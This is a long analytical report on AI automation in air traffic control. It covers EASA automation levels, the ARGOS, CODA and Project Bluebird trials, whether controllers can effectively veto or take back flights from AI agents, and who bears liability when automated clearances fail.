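|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggests a plan for every flight and sends approved clearances by data link | Approves, rejects or asks for a revision | 1B or 2A |
| 2 | Runs the flights that an algorithm assigns to it | Directs the others and can take individual flights back | 2B |
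| 3 | Runs all flights and raises an alert when one is outside its limits | Monitors on request or takes the flight back | 3A |

A delegated flight in the first Delft trial corresponds to mode 2. It also fits EASA's supervised automation, because the agent needed no approval for its clearances and the controller could intervene at any time. Level 2A fits poorly, since the controllers did not cross-check the agent's decisions and the arrangement was meant to spare them that work. In the final experiment, the controllers had less authority over an automated flight than they would have at Level 3A, because they could not override the agent even after an alert.

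Since a system's highest mode determines its level, ARGOS as a whole would be a Level 3A system even for a controller who only used mode 2. The Delft agent would have no level under EASA's current paper because it did not learn from data. ARGOS would probably have one because the center plans to use machine learning to predict climb rates and speeds.

ARGOS appears to be still in development in 2026. Hendrickx showed a prototype in 2023, and Santurbano described it in a keynote as a project under development that might later perform some tasks by data link. EUROCONTROL's factsheet still presents it as a vision of the center's next system. The center's review of 2025, published in January (EUROCONTROL, 2026), mentions exploring automation but does not name ARGOS, and announces plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years. None of these sources suggests that ARGOS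 sends clearances to live traffic.

Parts of the program are in use as aids, however. According to de Rooij, a display called LORD has shown controllers since 2024 which combinations of heading and level are free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. The factsheet describes the display of conflict-free solutions as a future ability, so it is out of date on this point. LORD leaves the choice to the controller, so its use is little evidence of how well she could take back a flight that ARGOS had been running.

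### Taking the traffic back

On average, the six controllers in the first trial directed about five aircraft by hand while the agent directed 16. If the agent had stopped, each controller would have had 21 aircraft to handle. Controllers at Maastricht normally handle that many, but not after ignoring three quarters of the traffic.

De Rooij studied this problem in a separate experiment with ten controllers. They resolved conflicts in simple still scenes, and then one or two automated flights appeared that they had not seen before. The time they needed to detect conflicts depended mostly on the number of new flights and much less on the total number. If a controller needed five seconds for each unfamiliar aircraft, she would need 80 seconds for 16 of them, which is too long to preserve separation in the head-on example with a two-minute alert.

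The five seconds are an assumption. Delegated flights were also not entirely new to the controllers in the first trial, because they had looked at each one at least once when deciding whether to delegate it. Controllers lose this underrated advantage if the system allocates the flights, as in ARGOS's second mode and the CODA trial.

Sharing flights with automation could plausibly keep controllers' skills fresh, but this is untested. The controllers kept many of the difficult flights, which should give them the best practice, but 90 minutes is too short to measure whether skills are lost or preserved. De Rooij recommends a minimum number of manual flights, even if the controller has to direct some routine ones that the automation could handle.

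Traffic growth is a greater threat to the controller's ability to take over from the automation. De Rooij reports that Maastricht hopes to use the reduced workload to run larger or busier sectors with the same staff. If a controller directed 12 flights by hand and the automation still had 77% of the traffic, the sector would hold 52 aircraft, more than twice what one person handles there today. She could still take back any single flight, but she could not direct all 52 by hand.

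According to Hendrickx, ARGOS's design requires traffic to be free of conflicts for the next eight minutes, with a margin that grows from 5 miles now to 8 miles at the end of that period. This would help if ARGOS failed, because its aircraft should stay apart for about eight minutes, provided they fly as predicted. The controller would inherit 40 aircraft, so she would have 12 seconds for each, including the time to issue any clearances. Unless the center caps the traffic, it would need other controllers ready to take some of it within those eight minutes.

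## The CODA trial of automatic flight allocation

In the first Delft trial, controllers chose which flights to delegate. CODA, a SESAR project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026, tested software that makes this choice. The software forecasts how busy a controller will be and how well she will cope, and proposes or makes transfers to an AI before her workload peaks. Researchers call this adaptive automation because the system starts the change in who does what, whereas in adaptable automation the human does. The project built only the part that allocates the work; the AI tools that would do the work were outside its scope, according to Bonelli's *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (2025).

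### From brain signals to a transfer

In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues describe CODA as a loop in which the system collects data on the traffic and the controller, predicts her workload, reallocates tasks and shows her the change. Her response then becomes new data for the system.

CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) lists two sensors for the final simulation: an EEG headset, which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, and a device that measures the skin's electrical conductance. The software uses such signals to estimate workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance. It also predicts which tasks the traffic will bring, such as a first radio contact or a handover to the next sector, and how the controller's mental state will develop. CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out* reports that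 the team recorded four controllers from Italy and Germany in November 2024, in scenarios meant to provoke different mental states.

Bonelli reports that the EEG measured workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance reliably in real time. The forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. Controllers tend to lose vigilance when they monitor automation, so the system would be poor at anticipating one of the main problems it could cause.

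Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, set out the rule that decides how much initiative the system takes. It uses three indices, for traffic, task load and mental state. Each is low (1), medium (2) or high (3), with one value for the present and one for the near future. A high mental-state value means that the controller has little capacity in reserve. The score for an index X is

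S = w₁ × X(now) + w₂ × X(predicted),

where the two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores sets the mode. Below a first threshold, the assistant only informs the controller. Above it, the assistant recommends transfers, and above a second threshold it starts them itself and notifies her. Minimum waiting times and separate thresholds for stepping down keep the mode from switching back and forth.

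Suppose both weights are 0.5 and the thresholds are 2 and 2.5. Traffic is medium now and will soon be high, which gives a score of 2.5. The controller shows little strain and is forecast to show none, so her mental-state score is 1. The highest score, 2.5, reaches the upper threshold, so the system starts transferring work by itself. This step requires a reliable estimate of her mental state, but the estimate does not have to show any strain, so under the formula as written, the system could take work from a controller it has just classified as coping well.

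In Veyrié and colleagues' own, more cautious example, the system starts transfers when traffic and task load are high and the controller also has reduced capacity. A developer would have to decide which version applies, because only theirs makes the controller's need for help a condition for transfer.

If the mental-state estimate becomes unreliable, the system is no longer allowed to start transfers. This protects the controller's authority but could add to her work. If an electrode slipped during a traffic peak, she would have to approve or make every transfer herself.

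The six values allow 3⁶ = 729 combinations, too many for anyone to review one by one. The team therefore also compressed them into a decision tree. A tree with at most four yes-or-no questions on any path has at most 16 outcomes. A safety analyst can read 16 rules, and the system can show the controller the one that applied. However, she cannot tell from a rule such as "strain is high, so increase automation" whether the reading was right. Veyrié and colleagues warn that many other influences affect physiological signals, that some mental states show up in them only after a delay, and that studies have produced conflicting results on some of the effects.

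### Approving a transfer or taking a flight back

The prototype in the final simulation had two settings. With low autonomy, a flight stayed with the controller unless she approved a proposal to give it to the AI. With high autonomy, selected flights went to the AI automatically, and she could take them back. A yellow circle marked the AI's flights, and a separate display showed the reason for each activation.

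Accounts of the project differ on what the AI may do with a flight. Veyrié and colleagues limit it to support tasks, such as preparing a handover or a routine change of transponder code. A task qualifies only if it involves no separation-related clearance, has no immediate effect on separation, is limited in time and consequences, and remains visible and reversible. A direct route may qualify if it shortens a flight and is free of conflicts, but the controller keeps any direct route that resolves a conflict. The assistant may not take over any flight in a detected or suspected conflict. Torsi and colleagues, by contrast, write that the system can relieve the controller of maintaining separation.

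The prototype allocated whole flights, which makes the narrower limits hard to keep. Bonelli gives the example of an aircraft that crosses the sector without affecting other traffic. If another aircraft then turns toward it to avoid a thunderstorm, the first flight is now in conflict and has to return to the controller. She would get it back just as it became difficult, after paying it less attention than her own flights. Veyrié and colleagues say CODA should not count as a mature Level 2B system, although EASA associates real-time reallocation with that level.

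### Four controllers in Madrid

The final simulation took place at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid from March 17 to 21, 2025, with four controllers from the international controllers' federation, IFATCA. They used a EUROCONTROL simulator and spoke by radio to people playing the pilots, whereas the first Delft trial had no radio calls. In one scenario traffic increased gradually, in another it decreased, and in the third it peaked suddenly twice, with medium traffic in between.

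The researchers combined physiological data, questionnaires and simulator logs into an index they call the human-machine performance envelope. The table below lists Bonelli's main results by the type of data he assigns to each outcome.

| Outcome | Type of data | Result with CODA |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Physiological | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Physiological | Reduced |
| Mental workload | Physiological | No significant change |
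| Situation awareness | Questionnaire | Improved |
| Conflicts | Simulator logs | Fewer in peak traffic |

Bonelli writes that workload did not change significantly because the controllers were still learning to use the system and had to monitor the AI's flights. Practice would reduce the first problem. The second is more serious, because the system transfers flights to relieve the controller, but a controller who remains responsible for those flights has good reason to keep watching them. If she watched them less, her workload would fall, but she would be less able to override the AI.

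Other accounts are more favorable. CODA (2025) announced improvements in workload, and Torsi and colleagues report a statistically significant drop in perceived workload in dense traffic, along with faster conflict detection. Controllers may have felt less burdened while their brain signals stayed the same. But Torsi and colleagues describe preliminary tests. Their co-author Bonelli later presented the final results, so the finding of no significant change deserves more weight.

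The improvement in awareness is doubtful if it comes from questionnaires alone, because the monitoring controllers in Willems and Truitt's experiment overestimated their own awareness. The reduction in conflicts is more relevant to safety, but Bonelli's presentation gives no figures for it and combines the results from the two settings, so it can't show whether automatic transfers worked better than approved ones. The three scenarios varied the amount of traffic but not the AI's reliability, so they provide little evidence of how well a controller would take flights back from an AI that was making mistakes.

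A trial with four participants can prove very little. Even if all four had done better with CODA, a sign test, which counts only how many people improved, would give a two-sided p-value of 2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125, above the usual 5% threshold. A paired t-test also uses the size of the differences, but with four people the average difference would have to be about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the differences to be significant. The trial could easily have missed a moderate change in workload.

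The numbers are even less useful for ruling out danger. Even if all four controllers had taken back every flight in time, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 53% among controllers in general, because at that rate four controllers would all succeed about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). More runs with the same four people would measure each of them better, but would not show how much controllers in general differ. The project placed CODA at readiness level 2 of 9, so it was testing whether the concept was feasible.

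### The limits expert controllers set

Veyrié and colleagues developed the interface in three workshops at ENAC in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight instructors, each with more than 15 years of experience, and several students took part. The instructors valued help with routine tasks but wanted to see what the assistant was doing and to be able to stop it.

In the version that started transfers automatically, the controller had five seconds to veto each one. The instructors called this "much too short" and suggested 10 or preferably 15. They also wanted to be able to reclaim a task until the assistant began it. These figures come from the last workshop, which only two instructors attended, but other evidence supports their complaint. The Shannon controllers in MUFASA took 5.4 seconds on average to answer a proposal, and five seconds could pass during one radio call.

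A simple model shows how workload affects the veto. Suppose a controller works in 20-second stretches, during which she speaks to a pilot, hears the readback and checks the result, and can't look at the assistant. Transfer notices appear at random moments. The table shows the share of veto windows that close before she can look.

| Veto window | Controller busy half the time | Controller busy 90% of the time |
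|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 38% | 68% |
| 10 seconds | 25% | 45% |
| 15 seconds | 13% | 23% |

The true shares would be higher, because she also needs time to judge the transfer after seeing the notice. With a five-second window, a very busy controller would miss two thirds of her chances to object. She could still take the flight back later if she noticed the transfer.

The instructors also wanted advance notice of mode changes. They plan about five minutes ahead and asked for a timeline covering five to six minutes, and one comment was that three minutes was uncomfortable. A five-to-six-minute preview would help more than a longer veto period, because the controller could refuse a transfer before the busy period began. However, the preview depends on a good forecast, and if it kept changing, the controller would have to monitor it too.

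They wanted a short notice explaining what changed, which flight it affects, why it happened now, what will follow if the controller does nothing, and how she can stop it. Further detail should appear only on request. A single word such as "FATIGUE" would be enough to describe her mental state. They also wanted a symbol beside anything the assistant had changed on the radar display, so that she would not mistake its actions for her own.

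One comment shows a problem with any override: "You don't want to lose time by checking." The instructors would use the assistant only if they didn't have to check it constantly, while the Madrid controllers had to monitor the AI's flights. Short notices make checking quicker, but a controller who never checks will catch errors only by chance. The instructors also recommended moderate use so that controllers keep their skills. This conflicts with a rule that increases automation whenever traffic is heavy, because heavy traffic gives controllers their most demanding practice.

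### Who decides how to divide the work

The best argument for automatic transfers is that delegating takes work. Approving ten transfers at 5.4 seconds each would take 54 seconds in the middle of a traffic peak. A controller that busy might approve them all without checking them. She may also fail to realize that she needs help. A system that acts on a forecast could relieve her before she falls behind.

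An overloaded controller has little attention left for judging which flights should go, so she is least able to refuse an automatic transfer when the system is most likely to make one. If the system mistakenly classes her as overloaded, it takes away flights she was coping with, and her knowledge of them begins to fade. A veto protects her mainly in that case, because she still has time to use it.

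CODA leaves the final decision to the controller, who can veto a transfer or reclaim a flight even when the system rates her as overloaded. In practice, though, much of the authority passes to whoever sets the weights and thresholds. Lowering the second threshold from 2.5 to 2 would let the system start transfers in medium traffic without a controller agreeing to each one. Veyrié and colleagues want these settings to be open to audit and adapted to each sector, which would at least make the choice of settings visible.

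Controllers have never had sole authority over how much traffic they handle. Supervisors split busy sectors, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking, which funded CODA, describes an assistant that might request a split as an alternative to more automation. The instructors in Toulouse also suggested alerting the supervisor when a controller was overloaded or tired. Someone who is not overloaded would then make the decision. A split also relieves the controller more fully, because a colleague, unlike an AI, takes over responsibility for the flights. But splitting a sector requires a spare controller, and the shortage of controllers is one reason for developing such systems.

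A center could also use the forecast to offer transfers five or six minutes before a peak, while the controller still has time to judge them. It could limit automatic transfers to kinds of flights she has agreed to in advance, such as overflights far from other traffic. Whether her override stayed effective would depend on how quickly she could take those flights back at the peak. Researchers could measure this by making the AI fail without warning in both settings.

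## Project Bluebird's tests of AI agents as controllers

A controller can use a veto well only if she can tell good controlling from bad. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, provides unusually direct evidence on whether experts can do this when an AI is in control. The partners built a digital copy of British airspace, let AI agents direct traffic in it, and had instructors from NATS's training college mark the agents as they would students.

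### A digital copy of London's airspace

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital copy of the airspace in the London Area Control Centre's 32 sectors. It draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Researchers can give an agent control of one sector while recorded traffic is replayed in the surrounding airspace. Inside that sector, a statistical model trained on past flights determines how each aircraft climbs, cruises and descends. The agent sees the wind forecast but not the actual wind, and the simulated pilots can respond late or misunderstand an instruction.

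This uncertainty affects anyone who has to judge a clearance. The model's best prediction of a Boeing 737-800's descent rate was wrong by 566 feet a minute on average, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. If an error of 566 feet a minute lasted two minutes, the aircraft would be more than 1,100 feet from its predicted altitude, which is more than the vertical separation minimum. Two aircraft whose predicted paths are safely apart can therefore still come too close.

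The partners have tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon, most thoroughly. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts and training materials. It deals with conflicts first, then tries to shorten routes and bring aircraft to their cruising levels. Falcon plans for all aircraft together, using an algorithm that repeatedly varies candidate routes and levels and builds on the best ones.

Neither agent learned its job from data, so they would have no AI level under EASA's Issue 02. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless places Bluebird's agents between Levels 2 and 3, because they can choose and carry out actions subject to some human override.

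### The trainees' exam

Carvell and colleagues adapted the exam from the five-month basic course that new NATS trainees take. They held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide what to ask of an agent. The adapted exam covers four of the course's six competencies. It leaves out human factors, such as resilience after a mistake. It also leaves out radio communication, because the agents send instructions through software. The agents could practise on about 30 exercises, but the exam exercises were new to them.

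Each agent controlled a fictional sector in three 30-minute runs. An instructor watched each run, graded each competency on a four-point scale and wrote a report to justify the grades. A certified assessor then considered the three reports and rated each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass.

| Agent and exam date | Competencies rated satisfactory | Competencies rated unsatisfactory |
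|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Neither agent passed, but Hawk improved a lot after its developers acted on the instructors' criticism. In January it failed to bring some aircraft to the levels agreed with neighboring sectors, but in August every aircraft reached its level. Pepper and colleagues call Hawk's second result close to a pass, though the one competency it failed concerns collisions.

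Both agents failed Safety, although neither lost separation. The assessor objected that they had not ensured separation, meaning that some clearances kept aircraft apart only if nothing unexpected happened. For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation over three runs, or 90 minutes. A supervisor who waited for a loss of separation would never have intervened, while one who applied the instructors' standard would have had reason to step in four or five times an hour.

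These grades are a poor guide to what AI can do now, because both rounds tested prototypes in 2025. Richard Cannon of NATS says in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that one agent failed because the team had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. A stronger agent might well pass today. A pass would still fall far short of a controller's license, because human trainees take this exam before advanced training.

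### How far the instructors agreed

Carvell and colleagues also tested how closely the markers agreed. They mixed replays of human trainees with replays of agents and had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 scenarios. Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two people rank the same performances in identical order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated, averaged 0.59. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64.

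The two figures are nearly the same finding. If *m* assessors rank the same performances,

average rho = (*m*W − 1) / (*m* − 1),

so a W of 0.64 with seven assessors corresponds to a rho of 0.58. W looks higher because it does not fall to zero when people rank at random. With seven assessors, it would still average one-seventh, or 0.14.

Carvell and colleagues describe the agreement as strong. They shuffled the scores many times and never got agreement close to the real figures, so chance cannot explain it. They also found no appreciable difference in consistency between the scores for agents and those for trainees. This suggests that experts can judge a machine's controlling about as consistently as a trainee's, which helps oversight.

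However, the instructors' agreement is much less reassuring for a controller who has to decide alone. Suppose the instructors' opinions are normally distributed with a rank correlation of 0.59. Two instructors comparing two performances would agree on which was better about 71% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. If each rejected the tenth of performances they thought worst, the second would reject only about 40% of those the first rejected.

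A panel is more reliable because individual differences partly cancel out. By the standard Spearman-Brown formula, the average score of *k* assessors has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between two of them. With *r* at 0.59, the reliability is 0.81 for three assessors and 0.91 for seven. An exam board can use several assessors and discuss their reports, but a controller deciding whether to cancel a clearance has at most a planning colleague beside her.

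The coefficients apply to half-hour performances, and a single clearance may be easier to judge. Most controllers would presumably object to a climb straight through another aircraft's level, whereas judging half an hour of planning depends on overall impression. But a controller may have only seconds to decide, while the instructors had nothing to do but watch and mark. Carvell and colleagues give no separate coefficient for Safety, where agreement matters most.

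An early override is more useful but harder to justify. Several minutes before a potential loss of separation, the controller still has plenty of time to act, but has to judge whether a clearance leaves enough margin, and the exam results suggest that experts would sometimes disagree. Recognising an actual loss of separation takes almost no judgement, since it is visible on the radar, but by then it is too late for an override to prevent it.

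A center could reduce this problem by giving controllers a test for stepping in early, such as whether the aircraft would stay apart if nobody issued another instruction. Software can estimate this. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent, Mallard, designed to check its own plans this way by simulating different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact before it commits to a plan. If a similar check ran separately from the agent and raised a warning, the controller would have a clear reason to act while there was still time. Mallard is at an early stage. It depends on fixed GPS-guided routes, and controllers have given it only preliminary reviews.

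### Judging the agents while they work

Procter and colleagues had controllers watch Hawk and Falcon in a simulated sector and comment aloud. For a selected flight, the display highlighted the other aircraft the agent was taking into account. Falcon's display also showed its plans, whereas Hawk does not plan beyond the next clearance.

The controllers used this information to find faults. They thought Hawk was too cautious about one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots, which closes the gap by only a mile every five minutes. They also could not understand why Hawk kept another flight on an assigned heading when it could have returned to its own route. Both criticisms concern unnecessary control, so a supervisor who acted on them might save fuel or a radio call but would not prevent a collision.

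Hawk was easier to understand than Falcon. One controller said Falcon's complete plans were "a lot to interpret", but they would also let a supervisor object before a clearance goes out. Kent and colleagues observe that optimization methods often produce routes that meet every formal requirement but look erratic to controllers. Requiring agents to control traffic in familiar ways would make mistakes easier to notice but somewhat reduce efficiency.

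One controller described becoming steadily more negative about an agent that twice failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This is a reasonable response to a repeated fault, but it could lead a supervisor to cancel sound clearances. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not measure how often the controllers' criticisms were right.

### How controllers learn when to distrust a tool

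Controllers already work with imperfect software. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) found from discussions with 12 controllers that they learn where a tool is weak, check it more carefully there, and pass on what they learn to colleagues. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool had flagged for a climbing aircraft were never conflicts, so controllers had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts".

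This way of learning works well when errors are common. If an agent made one error in 100 hours of supervised traffic, a single controller would take months to learn its weak points. Controllers in Britain work in regular teams of about 15, called watches. If all 15 supervised the agent and shared what they saw, the watch would see an error about every seven hours. A center could speed this up by collecting errors from every watch and using them to train controllers. But an update to the agent might make some of that knowledge obsolete.

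The controllers said that watches also differ in how they use the same equipment. One watch might therefore override an agent more often than another in identical traffic, which would be a reason to compare the two watches' decisions before relying on either.

In *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) combine interviews with observations in two British operations rooms. They point out that controllers also adjust their trust in each other, for instance by working more formally beside a newly qualified colleague. When they don't know a colleague, they can at least rely on the training and tests that person has passed. An exam like Bluebird's could eventually give controllers a similar initial basis for trusting an agent, but they would still have to learn how it tends to behave.

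British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, the approval to work a particular sector. Procter and Rouncefield cite this rule in their discussion of skill loss and suggest rotating roles and continuing hands-on work. If regulators counted time spent supervising an agent toward the 14 hours, a controller could go months without separating aircraft herself and still keep her validation. Counting only hands-on control would help the rule protect her ability to take over.

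In an article that Stuff republished in August 2026, Procter describes the controllers he spoke to as cautiously optimistic about AI. Some worried that they could not tell when to reject advice from a "black box". One found the idea of an AI support controller interesting "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea". Procter writes that NATS is committed to keeping humans in the loop for the foreseeable future.

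That commitment leaves the human's role open. NATS says on its project page that agents may one day "help and potentially advise" controllers, which suggests that people would still approve each clearance. But Procter and Rouncefield say the details of deployment are unspecified, and one of the two uses they consider likely would also keep a human in the loop, with an agent running a sector under a controller's supervision.

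### The live shadow trial

Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that Bluebird's partners planned to test an agent in 2026 using live traffic data from the London center. The agent would receive the data over a one-way link and send instructions only to simulated aircraft in the digital copy. Researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty.

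It is unclear whether this trial has taken place. In January 2026 Keane and colleagues still described it as an aim, and the ability to handle live data was in development. The partners do not appear to have published any results by early December. Cannon mentions an agent's "live trial" to CANSO, but the context suggests he means the trainees' simulator exam.

Even a successful shadow trial would be hard to interpret, because the simulated traffic soon differs from the real traffic. If the agent turns a flight by ten degrees and the real controller does not, the simulated and real flights will be about 7 miles apart after five minutes at 480 knots. From then on, the agent and the controller are handling different traffic, and the comparison depends on how accurately the digital copy predicts what would have happened. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the copy for its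 intended uses.

Like other shadow operations, the trial would not test a controller's override. The partners could test it by having another controller supervise the agent's simulated traffic, with the power to take flights back.

### How to test the controller's oversight

Testing an agent's competence does not measure how well a human can oversee it. An agent could pass the trainees' exam with full marks and its supervisor could still miss every rare mistake it made afterward, while controllers might reliably catch the mistakes of an agent that failed. Bluebird's instructors knew they were there to find faults, and they did not have to stop a clearance or take over the traffic.

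Bluebird has most of the equipment for an oversight trial. Pepper and colleagues report that controllers can take over individual aircraft in the digital copy, and that the system records everything needed to replay a session. NATS has already used a platform based on this technology to assess applicants for controller training (NATS, 2026). Qualified controllers could therefore supervise an agent in the digital copy over many sessions. Researchers could reintroduce mistakes from the agent's earlier simulations without warning, then record what the controllers noticed, what they cancelled and how long they took.

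Researchers could also use the digital copy to test whether each override improved the outcome. They could restart the simulation just before the override and run it 100 times with the controller's recorded instructions and 100 times with the agent left alone, varying the wind and the aircraft's performance. The simulation of a single sector runs at about 50 times real speed, so all 200 runs of a 30-minute scenario would take about two hours. If aircraft lost separation less often with the controller's instructions, her override was effective. This method would slightly underrate her, because the recorded instructions would not adapt to each variation as she would.

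Whether controllers agree about individual clearances needs a separate test. Several controllers could judge the same clearances, first within ten seconds and later with as much time as they wanted. If they agreed only when they had more time, a better display or an earlier warning might help. If they still disagreed, the center would first have to decide what counts as a reason to override.

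## Who is held responsible when the AI decides

A controller who fails to stop a bad clearance may have to answer for it even if nobody in her place could have stopped it. The fullest statement of this worry is IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025), a working paper for the annual conference of the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations. (ATCO is the usual abbreviation for a controller.)

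### The controllers' case

The law can already hold individuals liable for their own faults, organizations for how they run a service, and manufacturers for their designs. According to IFATCA's paper, the law does not deal with systems that act without an explicit human command, or with responsibility that passes from a controller to a machine during operation. The federation thinks liability could shift toward providers and technology companies as automation grows. Courts would then more often have to decide whether a product was defective rather than whether a person was careless, which requires different evidence. More parties would also be involved, including outside software vendors, and each could blame the others.

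IFATCA doubts that controllers would escape blame in practice. In its paper, it assumes that a controller who disregards a system's advice because she thinks it is wrong, as she is allowed to do, "will most certainly bear the liability" if the aircraft lose separation. Under IFATCA policy, by contrast, a controller is not responsible if an automated system's resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation.

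If courts and employers also judged overriding more harshly than following, she would have a reason to follow advice she distrusts. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's clearance leads to a loss of separation, and *b* the probability that her own alternative does. If things go wrong, others blame her with probability *k* when she followed the AI and with probability *m* when she overrode it. Her risk of blame is *ak* if she follows and *bm* if she overrides, so following protects her whenever

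*a*/*b* < *m*/*k*.

If a controller is five times as likely to be blamed when her override fails as when an automated clearance she accepted fails, she lowers her own risk of blame by accepting any automated clearance that is less than five times as dangerous as hers. Most controllers would presumably still put the aircraft's safety first, but the liability rule would expose them to more blame for doing so.

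The federation's policy manual already contained a remedy before 2025, stating that a controller's responsibility "shall be proportionally decreased" according to the level of automation and her ability to intervene. The 2025 paper proposed adding a sentence that would require controllers to know their roles and duties when they use AI, and accountability for decisions to be "clearly delineated". It is unclear whether the member associations adopted it. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026), an information paper for the next conference, does not mention the sentence and proposes no policy. It does develop the argument that responsibility should follow actual control and knowledge, and it says that controllers cannot reasonably be fully accountable for errors of opaque automation whose design and validation they cannot influence.

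The 2026 wording is better than the proportional rule, which combines two measures that can give different results. Two tools could both be at Level 2B even if one holds each clearance for 30 seconds before sending it and the other sends it at once. The controller's ability to intervene differs greatly between them, and fairness depends on that ability. Where controllers choose which flights to delegate, as in the first Delft trial, the proportional rule could also encourage them to give the automation the difficult flights to reduce their own liability. They would at least have to remain answerable for the decision to delegate.

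IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machine System Group (JCHMS)* (2024) argues that every failure is a human one, because people build and use technology, and that the task is to apportion responsibility among operators, designers, managers and others. It does not settle how much responsibility each should bear. Marc Baumgartner, who coordinates IFATCA's work with SESAR, suggests in *The future of Air Traffic Management* (2025) that the failure to address liability may be the "biggest elephant in the room". SESAR examined the subject years ago in a project called ALIAS. Baumgartner's paper argues that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until somebody settles the question of liability.

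### The pilots' demand for matching authority

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), argues that pilots, controllers and maintenance staff must have "a commensurate degree of control, understanding and authority" as long as they remain accountable for the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. The summary published with it, *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), calls for humans to retain full control and accountability in all operations.

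When humans lack control, IFATCA's policy would reduce their responsibility, whereas the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would not allow the arrangement at all. That is why the association, as Halldale reports, warns against giving AI even limited operational authority. If humans are to have what it calls "ultimate responsibility always", they must also make the decisions. IFATCA's policy also allows AI only as decision support, so its proportional rule matters most in the arrangements the federation opposes.

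ECA and IFALPA also worry that when people share decisions with an AI and it is unclear who is liable, they may choose the action that shifts liability away from themselves instead of the one with the best outcome. The comparison of *a*/*b* with *m*/*k* shows how this could happen without bad intent. The associations propose an AI that only presents options, with a confidence level for each, and has no more authority or liability than an ordinary aircraft system.

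This would make responsibility clearer but would not guarantee control, because a busy controller may approve proposals on trust. The associations' demand for reliable records is more helpful in a dispute. They want investigators to be able to reconstruct what the system showed the human at any moment, which would help establish what a controller could have known.

### EASA's position

EASA agrees with the pilots about accountability but not about authority. Issue 02 of its concept paper describes Level 2 as a partial release of authority to the AI, under the oversight of a user who "consistently remains accountable for the operations". EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice. At Level 3, the AI has full authority to make and implement decisions, and the agency says that future guidance will have to address how this transfer affects accountability.

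Level 2B automation complicates accountability more than EASA suggests. In the agency's example, a pilot and an AI share the task of descending an aircraft. The AI "takes responsibility for the speed", while the pilot takes responsibility for attitude and trim and does not interfere with the throttles. If the AI mismanages the speed, the pilot is accountable for a task she was supposed to leave to the AI. EASA may only mean that the AI performs the task, and the pilot can still override it. But a controller in the same position would want the distinction between performing a task and being responsible for it put in writing before an accident.

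One provision in Issue 02 could make a controller's accountability fairer. To rule out over-reliance, EASA expects the developer's tests to verify that end users can oversee the system. A demanding test would show whether a controller can reasonably be held accountable for missing a bad clearance. But the provision sets no pass rate, so the test's value depends on how hard the developer makes it.

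EASA can settle only part of this question, because it handles auditability and risk management but places other parts of accountability outside its remit. For example, the European ethics checklist that EASA adapted includes a question about whether a system has built-in mechanisms for redress when it harms people. EASA's answer is to monitor safety in operation and reduce risk through the design. This may prevent accidents, but it does not compensate people who are harmed.

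EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to Level 3, doesn't mention accountability. The post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the human as "still predominantly responsible" at Level 2B. If that reflects the proposal's wording, "predominantly" leaves room for others to share the responsibility. The post reports no rule about who is held responsible for an accident at Level 3. In September, EASA was still listing this as a question for authorities to ask.

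Level 3A leaves a gap in responsibility. Suppose the AI issues a bad clearance and raises no alarm while the controller is overseeing three sectors. She had no duty to watch each clearance, so there is little basis for blaming her, and nobody can punish the AI or make it pay compensation. The people who designed, approved and deployed the system could be held responsible, but no rule divides the duties among them. Aviation has written rules on responsibility for automation before. The rule for TCAS suspends the controller's responsibility for separation during an advisory. A similar rule for 3A could make her responsible for a flight only once she has accepted it back from the AI, with the provider responsible until then.

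### Forty seconds to catch a bad clearance

Level 2B is the harder case because the controller is supposed to be watching. In a hypothetical incident, an AI handling 16 of the 21 flights in a sector instructs one by data link to climb from 34,000 to 38,000 feet while another aircraft is crossing at 36,000. After a recent software update, the AI is using an outdated route for the crossing aircraft and predicts that it will turn away.

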